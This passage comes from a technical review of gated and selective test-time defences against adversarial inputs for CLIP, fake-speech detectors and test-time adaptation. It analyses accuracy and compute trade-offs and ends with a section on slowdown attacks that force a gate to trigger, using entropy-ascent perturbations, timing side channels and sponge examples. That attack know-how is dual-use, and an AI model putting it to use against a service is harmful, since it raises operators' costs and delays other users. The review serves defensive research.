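The gap counts only when the score falls. This suits fake-speech detection because every attacker wants to raise the same score. An image classifier with many classes has no single score that every attacker wants to raise, so a gate for images needs a different measure of change.

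Kayhan and Yan chose the threshold $\gamma$ and the two noise levels together, by searching for the values that gave the lowest error on a development set of clean and attacked recordings. This set contained the same three types of attack as the final test, so the chosen values may work less well against other attacks.

The test used 600 fake and 600 genuine recordings from ASVspoof 2019, a standard benchmark. The attackers had full access to the detector but didn't know about the defence. Kayhan and Yan measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the share of fakes accepted equals the share of genuine recordings rejected. Their combined error adds the rate on clean recordings to the average rate under the three attacks. DiffPure, the comparison method, uses the same diffusion model but purifies every recording at one fixed strength.

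| Detector | Combined error, no defence | DiffPure | DGAP | Attacked inputs flagged (%) | Harmless inputs flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 53.78 | 12.56 | 5.61 | 93.0 | 5.1 |
| RawGAT-ST | 23.99 | 11.26 | 5.18 | 94.4 | 2.1 |
| Res-TSSDNet | 50.85 | 29.69 | 21.65 | 90.0 | 23.9 |

DGAP had the lowest combined error on all three detectors. Its lead over the best alternative was smaller than its lead over DiffPure, since rounding the waveform to fewer levels gave a combined error of 9.58 on AASIST. Res-TSSDNet was much harder to defend because the gate flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless recordings, and most of the remaining error came from attacked recordings. An attacker who knows about the gate can also avoid many of the flags.

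To isolate the gate's effect, Kayhan and Yan compared three setups on the development set. They purified every recording at the strength that works best without a gate, every recording at DGAP's higher strength, and only the flagged recordings at that higher strength. The table gives the equal error rate in per cent on clean recordings and, after the slash, the average over the three attacks.

| Detector | All inputs, best single strength | All inputs, DGAP's strength | Flagged inputs only, DGAP's strength |
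|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.9 / 15.8 | 6.3 / 19.7 | 2.3 / 8.3 |
| RawGAT-ST | 1.3 / 19.4 | 4.0 / 23.8 | 1.3 / 9.7 |
| Res-TSSDNet | 1.5 / 24.8 | 1.5 / 26.1 | 1.1 / 21.3 |

The gate more than halves the error under attack on two detectors, almost entirely because it leaves most genuine recordings unpurified. Strong purification makes genuine speech harder to tell from fake speech, and the error under attack also counts genuine recordings that the detector rejects. The gate doesn't improve the treatment of attacked recordings, since those it flags get the same purification as before and those it misses get none.

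### The change under random noise

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, use random noise as the disturbance, which needs no diffusion model. Their defence, TTC (test-time counterattacks), adds noise $n$ of up to 4/255 per colour value to an image $x$ and measures how far CLIP's feature vector $f$ moves, relative to its length:

$$\tau(x) = \frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}.$$

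If attacks are fragile, adding noise should move the features of attacked images more than those of clean ones. Wu and colleagues, who designed one of the purifiers in the 2022 case study, had reported that attacked images are more sensitive to small noise. For CLIP, however, Xing and colleagues found that the features of attacked images moved unusually little under weak noise, and moved a lot only under stronger noise. They call this "false stability", and TTC therefore treats an image if its features move too little.

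Their theoretical explanation is less convincing than their measurements, which average over 100 images from each of 16 datasets. For small noise, $f(x+n)-f(x)\approx J(x)\,n$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. If the noise has variance $s^2$ in every pixel, the expected squared movement of the features is $s^2\|J\|_F^2$, where $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared derivatives. False stability therefore means that the derivatives are smaller overall at the attacked image. Xing and colleagues argue that the attack follows the direction in which the features respond most strongly, and that random noise has only a tiny component in this direction. But random noise has only a tiny component in any given direction at a clean image too, so this doesn't explain why the derivatives are smaller at the attacked image.

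If $\tau$ is below 0.2, TTC runs two steps of gradient ascent on the pixels, without needing a label, to move the features as far as possible from where they started. The idea is that the attacker has put the features in the wrong place, so moving them away can help CLIP classify the image correctly. TTC then averages the initial noise and the perturbations after each step, with weights of about 2%, 12% and 87%, adds this average to the image, and classifies the result.

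If $\tau$ is 0.2 or more, TTC skips the gradient steps but leaves the random noise in the image, which can lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 81.2% with TTC, and adding random noise to every image without any counterattack gave the same 81.2%. TTC probably skipped the gradient steps for almost every clean image, and the noise caused the drop. On ImageNet, noise alone barely changed clean accuracy (59.7% to 59.3%), but TTC reduced it to 49.4%, so TTC must have run the gradient steps on many clean images.

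Xing and colleagues chose the threshold using clean images, without assuming any particular attack, and also tried other values. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over the 16 datasets, under attacks that used ten gradient steps and a budget of 1/255. The attackers knew the model but not the defence.

| Threshold | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 61.5 | 2.7 |
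| 0.05 | 61.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.10 | 61.5 | 18.1 |
| 0.15 | 61.0 | 31.8 |
| 0.20 (default) | 59.8 | 39.2 |
| 0.25 | 57.3 | 42.6 |
| 0.30 | 54.2 | 43.9 |
| 0.40 | 47.8 | 44.5 |

Raising the threshold makes TTC treat more images. Going from the default of 0.20 to 0.40 raises accuracy by 5.4 points on attacked images but lowers it by 12.0 points on clean ones, so the gate is clearly worth having, and 0.20 is a reasonable compromise on average. But 0.20 works poorly on some datasets, such as CIFAR-10, where accuracy on attacked images rose from 28.8% at 0.20 to 52.4% at 0.40. Since the threshold only changes which images TTC treats, the default must have skipped at least a fifth of the attacked CIFAR-10 images.

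The threshold also depends on the model. Adversarially trained versions of CLIP react far less to small pixel changes, in some cases by orders of magnitude. When Xing and colleagues defended these versions, they still used the original CLIP to compute $\tau$.

### Two noise levels and a second view

Because attacked images move too little under weak noise and a lot under strong noise, the increase between the two should be a better signal than either movement alone. DefendCLIP, an earlier defence by Brahma and Biswas, uses this increase as its gate, and ReACT-CLIP builds on it. ReACT-CLIP adds weak and then strong Gaussian noise to the image, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.05, and measures the distances $d_{\text{low}}$ and $d_{\text{high}}$ that the features move. It then computes the relative increase

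$$r(x) = \frac{d_{\text{high}}(x)-d_{\text{low}}(x)}{d_{\text{low}}(x)}.$$

If a clean image moves by 0.10 under weak noise and 0.14 under strong noise, $r$ is 0.4. For an attacked image that moves by 0.05 and 0.20, $r$ is 3. DefendCLIP corrects every image with $r$ above 0.35, so it would correct both the clean image and the attacked one.

Malik and colleagues found that $r$ separates clean images well from moderate and strong attacks but overlaps for weak ones. They therefore added a second signal. ReACT-CLIP shifts or distorts the image slightly, adds mild blur, noise and colour changes, and compares CLIP's class probabilities before and after. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence $J(x)$, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ if they don't overlap at all. Clean images usually keep their predictions under such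 changes, while attacked ones often don't. The gate corrects the image if

$$r(x) + J(x) \ge 0.7 .$$

The clean image with $r=0.4$ now passes if its prediction is stable. A weakly attacked image with $r=0.3$, which DefendCLIP would skip, gets a correction if $J$ is at least 0.4. With natural logarithms, $J$ is always slightly below 0.7, so even a very unstable prediction gets a correction only if $r$ is above zero.

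Malik and colleagues measured how often each gate is correct, using only images that the undefended CLIP gets right. With $r$ alone, 74.2% of clean images passed untouched, and the gate caught 85.2% of attacks with a budget of 1/255. With both signals, these figures rose to 95.4% and 93.2%. The threshold also changed, from 0.35 to 0.7, but changing the threshold on $r$ alone could not have raised both figures, so the second signal must add information. Both gates caught more than 99.7% of attacks at 4/255 and above.

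The correction takes no gradient steps. ReACT-CLIP makes ten noisy copies of the image, averages their features, and moves the original features to this average and then the same distance beyond it. The standard deviation of the noise is $0.03 + 0.042\,r$, so it is 0.047 for $r=0.4$ and 0.156 for $r=3$. Malik and colleagues fitted this line to attacked images from Caltech256 alone and used it everywhere. They chose the gate's threshold of 0.7 as a compromise after comparing several values on clean and attacked images.

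The next table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 12 datasets. AOM is an older method that applies one fixed correction to every image, and DefendCLIP adds a gate to the same correction.

| Correction | Gate | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Fixed (AOM) | None | 50.6 | 55.9 | 49.6 | 13.3 |
| Fixed (DefendCLIP) | $r$ | 62.7 | 47.4 | 46.9 | 10.6 |
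| Varies with $r$ | $r$ | 62.5 | 53.8 | 61.8 | 60.5 |
| Varies with $r$ (ReACT-CLIP) | $r + J$ | 65.4 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 59.8 |

AOM and DefendCLIP differ only in the gate, because Malik and colleagues ran AOM by switching off the gate in DefendCLIP's code. The gate raised accuracy by 12.1 points on clean images but lowered it by 8.4 points against weak attacks, many of which it missed. At 16/255, the gate caught every attack but still lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, probably because of images that CLIP gets wrong even without an attack. Malik and colleagues left these images unattacked in the test, and without a gate, the correction happens to fix some of them.

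Varying the correction made the biggest difference against strong attacks, but this row of the table may overstate the benefit because the comparison also seems to change the size of the correction. DefendCLIP moves the features by 1.2 times their distance to the average, while ReACT-CLIP moves them by 2 times their distance. The better gate then added 2.9 points on clean images and 4.7 points against weak attacks, and lost less than one point against the other attacks.

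These accuracies under attack aren't robust accuracies in the strict sense. ReACT-CLIP's accuracy rose from 58.5% to 61.0% when the attacker's budget grew from 1/255 to 4/255, but worst-case accuracy can't rise with the budget, because every perturbation within 1/255 is also within 4/255. Malik and colleagues explain that weak attacks are harder to tell from clean images. This is plausible, but if it's right, an attacker with the larger budget would do better by not using all of it. As in the TTC experiments, the attacks target the undefended CLIP, and a larger perturbation mostly makes them easier to detect.

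### A detector inside the model

A defender can fit a detector to examples of attacks instead of disturbing the input. In *Backdoor as Probe* (BaP), Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build such a detector into CLIP. The idea comes from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker secretly alters a model so that a certain trigger produces an output the attacker chooses. In BaP, the defender alters the model, and the trigger is the change that an attack causes in the model's activations.

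To find the trigger, Wang and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded the activations $h$ at one point in the sixth layer, for both the clean and the attacked versions. They averaged the differences to get a typical shift $\bar\Delta$. A singular value decomposition of the clean activations then gave a set of directions $v_j$, each with a value $\sigma_j$ that measures how active clean images are in that direction. From the 256 least active directions, they built the trigger direction

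$$t \propto \sum_j \frac{v_j\cdot\bar\Delta}{\sigma_j^2}\,v_j .$$

A direction gets a large weight if attacks shift the activations strongly along it and clean images produce little activation along it. This weighting is close to Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical statistical method for separating two groups.

The defender then changes the layer's weight matrix $W$ so that activity along $t$ produces extra output along a second direction $y$:

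$$W' = W + \frac{y\,t^\top}{\|t\|^2}.$$

Wang and colleagues derive $y$ from an arbitrary phrase such as "a white teapot" and restrict it to output directions that clean images hardly use. The gate measures the output along $y$. With $\hat y$ and $\hat t$ as the same directions scaled to length 1, and with the paper's settings of 40 for the length of $y$ and 5 for that of $t$, this comes to

$$p(x) = \hat y\cdot W'h(x) = \hat y\cdot W h(x) + 8\,\hat t\cdot h(x).$$

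BaP treats the image if $p(x)$ is at least 1.93, and it uses the same threshold on every dataset. If the first term is zero, a component of 0.24 along $\hat t$ is enough to trigger treatment. The image passes through this layer anyway, so the gate adds almost no computation.

In a test with 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images from one dataset, the values of $p$ for the two groups overlapped heavily before the edit. After it, the values stayed near zero for clean images and were much higher for attacked ones. This is good evidence that $t$ is a useful direction, but it doesn't show that the backdoor is necessary. The activations $h$ come from before the edited weights, so a defender could compute $\hat t\cdot h$ directly and leave the model unchanged. The edit also changes the input to later layers, which could reduce accuracy.

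If the gate flags an image, BaP takes two gradient steps that move the image's features away from their current position, much like TTC's counterattack. One more step moves the activations towards those of typical clean images. Averaged over 16 datasets, with ten-step attacks at 1/255, this raised accuracy on attacked images from 1.0% to 52.3% and reduced clean accuracy from 63.6% to 61.1%. In the same test, R-TPT, the prompt-tuning defence that treats every image, scored 51.2% on attacked images and 63.3% on clean ones. The gate therefore didn't give BaP better clean accuracy than R-TPT, and its main advantage is speed.

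Because Wang and colleagues fitted the detector to one type of attack, it might have missed others. On ImageNet, they tried seven combinations of attack method and goal at a budget of 4/255, and accuracy stayed between 34.6% and 42.4%. Results varied more on other datasets. Under AutoAttack, a stronger standard attack, BaP was more accurate than R-TPT on general object datasets (35.3% against 28.4%) but less accurate on fine-grained ones, such as car models and flower species (17.4% against 42.8%). These accuracies combine the gate and the treatment, so we can't tell from them which of the two failed.

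Such figures depend heavily on the treatment. With the same gate, removing the two steps away from the current features lowered accuracy on attacked images from 52.3% to 22.3% and raised clean accuracy from 61.1% to 62.3%. Only treated images can be affected, so the gate must have flagged at least 1.2% of the clean ones.

Wang and colleagues also tested BaP on LLaVA, a model that uses CLIP to describe pictures in words. They used 100 photographs and had a language model grade the captions. On clean photographs, the captions scored 99.9 out of 100 with BaP and 84.4 with TTC, so BaP's gate was much better at leaving harmless images alone. On attacked photographs, BaP raised the score only from 21.1 to 24.6 for one attack and from 19.1 to 23.6 for another.

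## How much computation does skipping save?

If one forward pass of the static model counts as 1, the average cost per input of a selective defence is

$$\text{cost} = 1 + g + qT .$$

Here $g$ is the extra work of running the selection rule on each input, $q$ is the share of inputs selected for treatment, and $T$ is the extra work of treating one input. Treating every input without a selection rule takes $1+T$ work per input, so the rule saves computation only if $g < (1-q)\,T$, that is, if it takes less work than the treatment it avoids.

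Suppose the classifier takes 1 pass, the purifier takes 40, and a gate takes $g=3$ extra passes and sends 5% of the inputs to the purifier. The average number of passes per input is then $1+3+2=6$, instead of 41 without the gate. If the purifier takes only 3 passes, the same gate raises the average from 4 to 4.15. The average never falls below $1+g$, however few inputs the gate selects.

With an update filter, $T$ is roughly one backward pass, and $g$ is close to zero because the forward pass already provides the entropy. The filter can't skip the forward pass, so the possible saving is modest. With a gate, $T$ can be tens or hundreds of passes, so the possible saving is much larger, but many gates also require a lot of computation.

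The two kinds of rule also save time for different people. EATA makes its predictions before it updates the model, so skipping an update only shortens the wait for later batches. With a gate, the person who sent a selected input waits while it is treated.

### Backward passes and seconds

Niu and colleagues counted EATA's backward passes on several sets of images. The table also gives EATA's running time relative to Tent's, estimated from these counts. Tent makes a backward pass for every image. In the estimates, $b$ is the time a backward pass takes divided by the time a forward pass takes.

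| Images | Number | Backward passes | Selected share | Time relative to Tent, $b=0.92$ | Time relative to Tent, $b=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, level 5, average of 15 corruptions | 50,000 | 25,150 | 50% | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet-C, level 5, Gaussian noise | 50,000 | 19,121 | 38% | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, cartoons and other renditions) | 30,000 | 14,800 | 49% | 1.01 | 0.83 |
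| CIFAR-10-C, average of all corruptions and levels | 10,000 | 8,153 | 82% | 1.34 | 1.15 |

The variant without the penalty against forgetting needed slightly more backward passes: 26,031 on ImageNet-C, 14,847 on ImageNet-R and 8,192 on CIFAR-10-C.

For Gaussian noise, EATA skipped 62% of the backward passes, but its running time on a V100 GPU was only 10% shorter than Tent's (102 seconds against 113). The saving was small because PyTorch, the software library that Niu and colleagues used, computes gradients for a whole batch even if the loss ignores some of the images. To get any speed-up, they first ran all the images forward without gradients, then ran the selected ones forward again and did the backward pass on those alone.

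The average cost per image with this workaround is $1+q(1+b)$, compared with $1+b$ for Tent. The workaround therefore saves time only if

$$q < \frac{b}{1+b}.$$

When the whole network is trained, $b$ is usually about 2, because the backward pass computes gradients for both the activations and the weights, and each takes about as much work as a forward pass. Tent and EATA update only the normalisation layers and can leave out most of the weight gradients, so their $b$ should be closer to 1. The two measured times imply a $b$ of 0.92 if they consist entirely of network passes. Any fixed overhead, such as loading images, would make the true value somewhat higher.

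With a $b$ of 0.92, EATA is faster than Tent only if it selects fewer than 48% of the images. It does so on Gaussian noise, but not on average over all fifteen corruptions. Niu and colleagues reported times only for Gaussian noise, where EATA skips more images than usual, so their workaround may save no time on a typical corruption. With a $b$ of 2, the limit rises to 67%, and EATA would be faster on both ImageNet sets. On CIFAR-10-C, it would be slower than Tent with either value.

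Niu and colleagues call this an engineering problem and point out that an ideal implementation would run each image forward only once. At a $b$ of 0.92, such an implementation would take about 80 seconds on the Gaussian-noise images. Even a filter that rejected every image would need about 59 seconds for the forward passes, so no filter could save more than about half of Tent's running time here.

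The operator does not directly set the share of inputs that EATA selects. At level 5 of Gaussian noise, the entropy test reduced the number of backward passes from 50,000 to 26,694, and the redundancy test reduced it further to 19,121. At the milder level 3, the counts after each test were 37,943 and 29,051. EATA therefore saves the least computation on easy images, where the model is most confident and has the least need to adapt. The number of backward passes also rose, from 25,150 to 28,243 per corruption, when the model adapted across all the corruptions without a reset, perhaps because it grew more confident over time.

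The share of images that pass also depends on the network. In *Bag of Tricks for Fully Test-Time Adaptation*, Mounsaveng, Chiaroni and colleagues (2023) applied the same entropy threshold to the same Gaussian noise, but used a ResNet-50 with group normalisation. Fewer than 13,000 of the 50,000 images (26%) passed, compared with 53% for the entropy test in EATA's experiment. They report no running time. If a backward pass took as long as a forward pass, skipping would still take about 24% less time than Tent, even with a second forward pass for each selected image.

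In *SNAP*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2025) timed several adaptation methods on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer. On ImageNet-C, EATA took 32.0 seconds per batch, 17% less than Tent's 38.3. On CIFAR-100-C, a similar benchmark with smaller images, EATA took 4.25 seconds, 6% less than Tent's 4.54. SAR also filters images by entropy, but it took 78.2 seconds on ImageNet-C, twice as long as Tent, because it computes two gradients for the images it selects.

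### Updating once every few batches

SNAP saves computation by updating the model only once every $k$ batches. On its own, this would leave most of the stream unused and reduce accuracy, so SNAP keeps a memory the size of one batch and fills it with images from all the batches since the last update.

An image enters the memory if the model's confidence in its predicted class is above a threshold. When the memory is full, SNAP removes an image from an over-represented class, choosing the one least typical of the recent stream. To measure this, it takes the mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$ of the image's features just before the first normalisation layer and compares them with running averages $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$:

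$$W(x) = \sqrt{(\mu_x-\mu_d)^2+(\sigma_x-\sigma_d)^2}.$$

In a preliminary test on Gaussian noise, adapting on the 20% of images closest to the average gave 26.7% accuracy, compared with 18.5% for the 20% farthest away.

Between updates, SNAP normalises the activations with the means and spreads of the images in memory. It shifts these towards the values of the current batch only where the two differ by more than about four standard errors. This takes very little computation and adapts the model to a change in the data without a backward pass.

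For ImageNet-C, the table gives accuracy in per cent and, after the slash, seconds per batch on the Raspberry Pi. CoTTA is a much slower method that updates all the model's parameters and averages predictions over altered copies of each image.

| Method | Update on every batch | Update on every tenth batch | Every tenth batch, with SNAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 39.5 / 38.3 | 35.5 / 18.0 | 39.0 / 18.8 |
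| EATA | 42.6 / 32.0 | 36.6 / 16.0 | 38.2 / 17.5 |
| SAR | 39.3 / 78.2 | 38.6 / 21.4 | 42.0 / 24.0 |
| CoTTA | 28.7 / 300.2 | 27.8 / 162.0 | 30.2 / 163.2 |

SNAP halved Tent's running time and lowered its accuracy by only half a point. It made SAR three times as fast and also more accurate. EATA lost 4.3 points of accuracy with SNAP, although Cha and colleagues say in their abstract that SNAP keeps the loss below 3.3%.

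Updating on every tenth batch instead of every batch only halves Tent's running time, because Tent still runs a forward pass on every batch. Based on the two Tent timings without SNAP, the forward pass takes about 16 seconds per batch and the update about 23. Updating on every hundredth batch instead of every tenth would therefore save only about two more seconds per batch on average.

Cha and colleagues' headline result is a 93% saving in time for CoTTA on CIFAR-10-C, with an update on every tenth batch and no loss of accuracy. Skipping updates can't explain all of this saving, because if one batch in ten still takes the full time, the average can't fall by more than 90%. Either something else also made the version with fewer updates faster, or the timings are unreliable.

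SNAP works even when it updates the model on only 1% of batches. With SNAP, Tent's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C stayed between 77.1% and 81.7% for update rates from 1% to 50%, compared with 80.4% when Tent updated on every batch.

Choosing images with low entropy worked poorly when updates were rare. With Tent on CIFAR-10-C and an update on every tenth batch, it gave an accuracy of 75.7%, compared with 77.1% for choosing images at random and 79.0% for the full version of SNAP. Low entropy also did worse than random choice with the other four adaptation methods that Cha and colleagues tried. They suggest that the model learns too slowly from such images. This fits the formula for the entropy gradient, which shrinks to zero as a prediction becomes certain. Small steps are enough for EATA because it takes many of them.

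These times are all averages, and a batch on which the model updates still takes as long as before because PyTorch runs the backward pass as a single block. Cha and colleagues suggest spreading the backward pass over several batches but haven't done so. For a self-driving car or a medical monitor, an occasional long delay may matter more than the average.

Measuring accuracy and running time separately can also make slow methods look better than they are, because the evaluation holds back each test image until the model is ready. Cha and colleagues mention a protocol that instead gives slow methods fewer images to adapt on. If a method takes twice as long per batch as the stream allows, it can adapt on only about half of the batches. Under this protocol, a filter that saves time could improve accuracy by letting the model keep up with the stream. Cha and colleagues don't use the protocol,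 so their results don't show how large this effect is.

### Gates in front of slow defences

DGAP, the gated purifier for fake-speech detectors, illustrates both the large savings and the floor. Kayhan and Yan timed its parts on an RTX A6000 GPU. To calculate the average time for harmless recordings, they multiplied the time for strong purification by the share of recordings flagged, then added the time for the probe and the scoring. The table gives all times in seconds per recording.

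| Detector | Probe | Strong purification | Harmless recordings flagged | Average for harmless recordings | Purifying everything at the best single strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 6.05 | 42.34 | 5.1% | 8.23 | 24.2 |
| RawGAT-ST | 9.07 | 45.36 | 2.1% | 10.06 | 24.2 |
| Res-TSSDNet | 9.07 | 24.19 | 23.9% | 14.87 | 18.1 |

The last column is an estimate based on the noise levels that worked best without a gate. In Kayhan and Yan's timings, purification time is proportional to the noise level, at about 0.15 seconds per level.

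For AASIST, DGAP takes 81% less time on harmless recordings than strongly purifying all of them would. Without a gate, however, a weaker setting gives better results, so it is the more realistic comparison. Compared with that setting, DGAP is 2.9 times as fast on AASIST, 2.4 times on RawGAT-ST and only 1.2 times on Res-TSSDNet, where the gate flags far more harmless recordings.

The probe accounts for most of the remaining time, at 74% of the average on AASIST and 90% on RawGAT-ST. A gate that never flagged a harmless recording would reduce the AASIST average only from 8.23 to 6.08 seconds, so a faster probe would help more than a more accurate one. The detector alone scores a recording in at most a few hundredths of a second, so DGAP still makes processing a harmless recording more than 200 times slower.

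A flagged recording takes longer than it would without the gate, because DGAP purifies the original recording from scratch and can't reuse the probe's work. The total on AASIST is about 48 seconds. Harmless recordings that the gate flags by mistake take just as long as attacked ones.

ReACT-CLIP's gate doesn't save any computation in the procedure that Malik and colleagues describe, because the procedure computes the correction before the gate determines whether to use it. Every image takes 14 forward passes: one for the original, two for the noisy copies that the gate compares, ten for the copies that the correction averages, and one for the slightly altered view. The gate protects accuracy on clean images, but the defence needs more passes than AOM, which corrects every image and takes 11.

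Running the gate first would save computation, because the gate needs only four of the 14 passes and the other ten would run only on flagged images. The gate flagged 4.6% of the clean images that CLIP classifies correctly. If it flagged the same share of all clean images, the average would be $4+0.046\times10\approx4.5$ passes, a saving of about two-thirds. The true share is probably a little higher, because images that CLIP gets wrong are likely to be less stable. Malik and colleagues give pass counts but no running times, and the saving in time may be smaller because a GPU can process the ten extra copies in one batch.

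The gate in *Backdoor as Probe* has a much lower minimum overhead. Its $g$ is close to zero, so nearly all the extra computation comes from the images it selects.

### Making the treatment cheaper for every input

A designer can also reduce $T$ instead of $q$. *DBLP* does this for diffusion purification, using what is known as a consistency model. Such a model learns to jump from any point along the denoising path straight to the clean image:

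$$f(x_t,t)=f(x_{t'},t') \quad\text{for all noise levels } t \text{ and } t'.$$

Purification then takes one or a few steps. Because fewer steps can lose fine detail, DBLP also guides the model with edges extracted from the received image. The training pairs include adversarial noise, so the model learns to produce the clean image instead of the attacked one.

DBLP's claimed time of 0.2 seconds per image is about the average that DiffPure could reach with a very good gate. In the *NADD* timings, DiffPure took 4.13 seconds per ImageNet image, so a gate that took no time and flagged 5% of images would bring the average down to 0.21 seconds. If the gate ran a diffusion probe that took as long, relative to the purifier, as DGAP's does on AASIST, the average would be about 0.8 seconds. The comparison is rough because these times come from different papers. DBLP takes about the same time for every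 image, whereas with the gate a flagged image still takes at least 4.13 seconds and the average rises as more images are flagged.

The fast purifier can be at least as robust as the slow one. In DBLP's own tests on CIFAR-10, it reached a robust accuracy of 58.4% under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure. An adversarially trained classifier reached 70.7% without any purification, but it scored only 8.5% against $\ell_1$ attacks and 29.0% against $\ell_2$ attacks, where DBLP scored 64.4% and 59.4%. Adversarial training is therefore hard to beat on running time when the defender knows what kind of attack to expect, but some extra computation at test time may be worthwhile when the defender doesn't.

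Sometimes a faster setting of the same defence saves enough time without skipping. Using 16 views instead of 64 in R-TPT saves as much time as skipping about two-thirds of the images with a gate that takes no time to run.

The form of model adaptation that needs the least computation is to recompute the batch-normalisation statistics from the test images, without a backward pass. In Niu and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet-C, this reduced the average error from 82.0% to 66.5% with a single forward pass per image. Tent and EATA, which use gradients to update parameters, reduced it to 57.4% and 52.2% respectively. Recomputing the statistics alone therefore gave about half of EATA's improvement.

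Skipping can be combined with a treatment that needs less computation, but each reduces how much the other can save. A gate in front of a purifier that takes 0.2 seconds can save at most 0.2 seconds per image, and a diffusion probe could easily take up most of that time. With a fast purifier, the main reason to keep a gate is to protect accuracy on clean inputs.

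## Can an attacker make the defence run on every input?

A gate saves computation only as long as most inputs don't trigger the defence, and an attacker can send inputs that do. The attack succeeds if it runs up the operator's computing bill or makes other users wait, even if it causes no wrong predictions.

Suppose that treatment takes 100 passes, that the gate takes almost no extra work, and that 5% of ordinary inputs trigger treatment. With the cost model from the previous section, an input takes $1+0.05\times100=6$ passes on average. If every input triggers treatment, the average is 101. If an attacker sends a share $\varphi$ of the traffic, and all of those inputs trigger treatment, the average is

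$$1+100\,[\,0.05\,(1-\varphi)+\varphi\,]=6+95\,\varphi .$$

| Attacker's share of traffic | Average passes per input |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6 |
| 1% | 7 |
| 5% | 10.8 |
| 10% | 15.5 |
| 50% | 53.5 |
| 100% | 101 |

Each attacking input takes as much computation as 17 ordinary ones, so an attacker with about 6% of the traffic doubles the average computation per input. This attack has less effect on a gate that saves less computation. If half of all ordinary inputs triggered treatment, the average would be 51 passes per input, and an attacker could at most double it.

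The average can't rise above $1+g+T$ passes per input, which is only $g$ more than treating every input without a gate. The attack is therefore most dangerous for operators who bought less hardware because they relied on the gate. Suppose a server can run 1,000 passes per second, receives 100 inputs per second, and normally runs 600 passes per second. If an attacker sends 4.2% of the inputs, the average rises to 10 passes per input and the server reaches its limit. Above that share, inputs arrive faster than the server can process them, and other users wait longer and longer.

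### Which inputs trigger treatment

If the gate skips confident inputs, an attacker with access to the model can perturb an input by gradient ascent on the prediction entropy, which lowers the probability of the leading class until the prediction is uncertain enough to trigger the defence. The attacker doesn't always need a perturbation, since some ordinary photographs trigger the defence too. If 5% of them do, an attacker who tries 90 photographs on a copy of the model has a 99% chance of finding at least one.

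An attacker without a copy may be able to tell from the response time whether an input passed the gate. With the AASIST detector, DGAP, the gated defence for fake-speech detectors, takes about 6 seconds if a recording passes the gate and 48 seconds if it doesn't. That difference would be obvious even over a slow connection.

Gates that check for signs of an attack are even easier to trigger, because an ordinary adversarial example is enough. Based on Kayhan and Yan's timings and detection rates, DGAP with AASIST would take about 45 seconds on average to process an attacked recording, 5.5 times as long as a harmless one. A more accurate detector wouldn't help, since this attacker wants the gate to detect the attack.

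An update filter like EATA's skips inputs that are repetitive or that the model is uncertain about, so the attacker needs varied inputs that the model classifies confidently. Clear photographs from all the classes in turn should be enough. They keep EATA's running average of predictions even across the classes, so very confident predictions continue to pass the redundancy test.

The attacker gains much less here than with a gate. With Niu and colleagues' two-stage implementation and their measured running times, raising the share of selected inputs from 50% to 100% increases the average running time by about half, from the equivalent of 1.96 forward passes to 2.92. In a simple PyTorch implementation, selecting every input adds almost no time because skipping saves almost none.

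### Slowdown attacks on other systems

No slowdown attack on test-time adaptation appears to have been published. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on object detectors, adaptive networks and language models, but none of its representative examples targets a selective defence. The evidence therefore has to come from other systems whose computation depends on the input.

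Sponge examples, which Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2021, are an early attack of this kind. According to Gu and colleagues' survey, they often increased the energy use and running time of language models about 30-fold, and one raised a translation service's response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. Most of the increase came from longer inputs and outputs. For images, *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) describes two ways to craft sponge examples, a genetic algorithm that starts from random images and a gradient-based search. Both instead increase the number of non-zero activations, which takes more energy on hardware that skips zeros.

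A later study couldn't reproduce the original results and found an increase of at most about 3% on image classifiers. We can therefore learn little from sponge images about selective defences, where the attacker gains by triggering extra passes rather than by making each pass use slightly more resources.

Early-exit networks are a closer match. They have small classifiers attached to intermediate layers and stop at the first one confident enough. In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) attacked them with DeepSloth, which uses projected gradient descent to push the output of every exit towards equal probabilities for all classes. The attack could change each colour value by at most 0.03, roughly the usual 8/255.

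Hong and colleagues measured how well a network used its early exits on a scale from 0 (no input stops early) to nearly 1 (most stop very early). On CIFAR-10, DeepSloth reduced this score from 0.77 to 0.01 for a network based on VGG-16, a standard image classifier. Accuracy fell from 88% to 13%, but a variant that left the correct class slightly ahead kept accuracy at 81% and still reduced the score to 0.02. An operator who monitors only accuracy could easily miss this variant.

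Ordinary adversarial attacks mostly failed to slow the networks down, and some made them faster, because the early exits predicted a wrong class with high confidence. An attack that increases the compute used by an entropy-gated defence therefore needs a different objective from one that causes errors.

In an experiment that closely matches the worked example above, they ran the part of the network up to the first exit on a local device and sent uncertain images to the rest of the network in the cloud. DeepSloth raised the share of CIFAR-10 images sent to the cloud from 5% to 96%, and the average delay from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds. On Tiny ImageNet, where 67% of images already went to the cloud, the delay rose only from 7.4 to about 11 milliseconds. As Gu and colleagues explain in their survey, the paper's headline figure of a 1.5- to 5-fold slowdown compares the added delay with the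 2 milliseconds that the attacker takes on each image, not with the normal delay.

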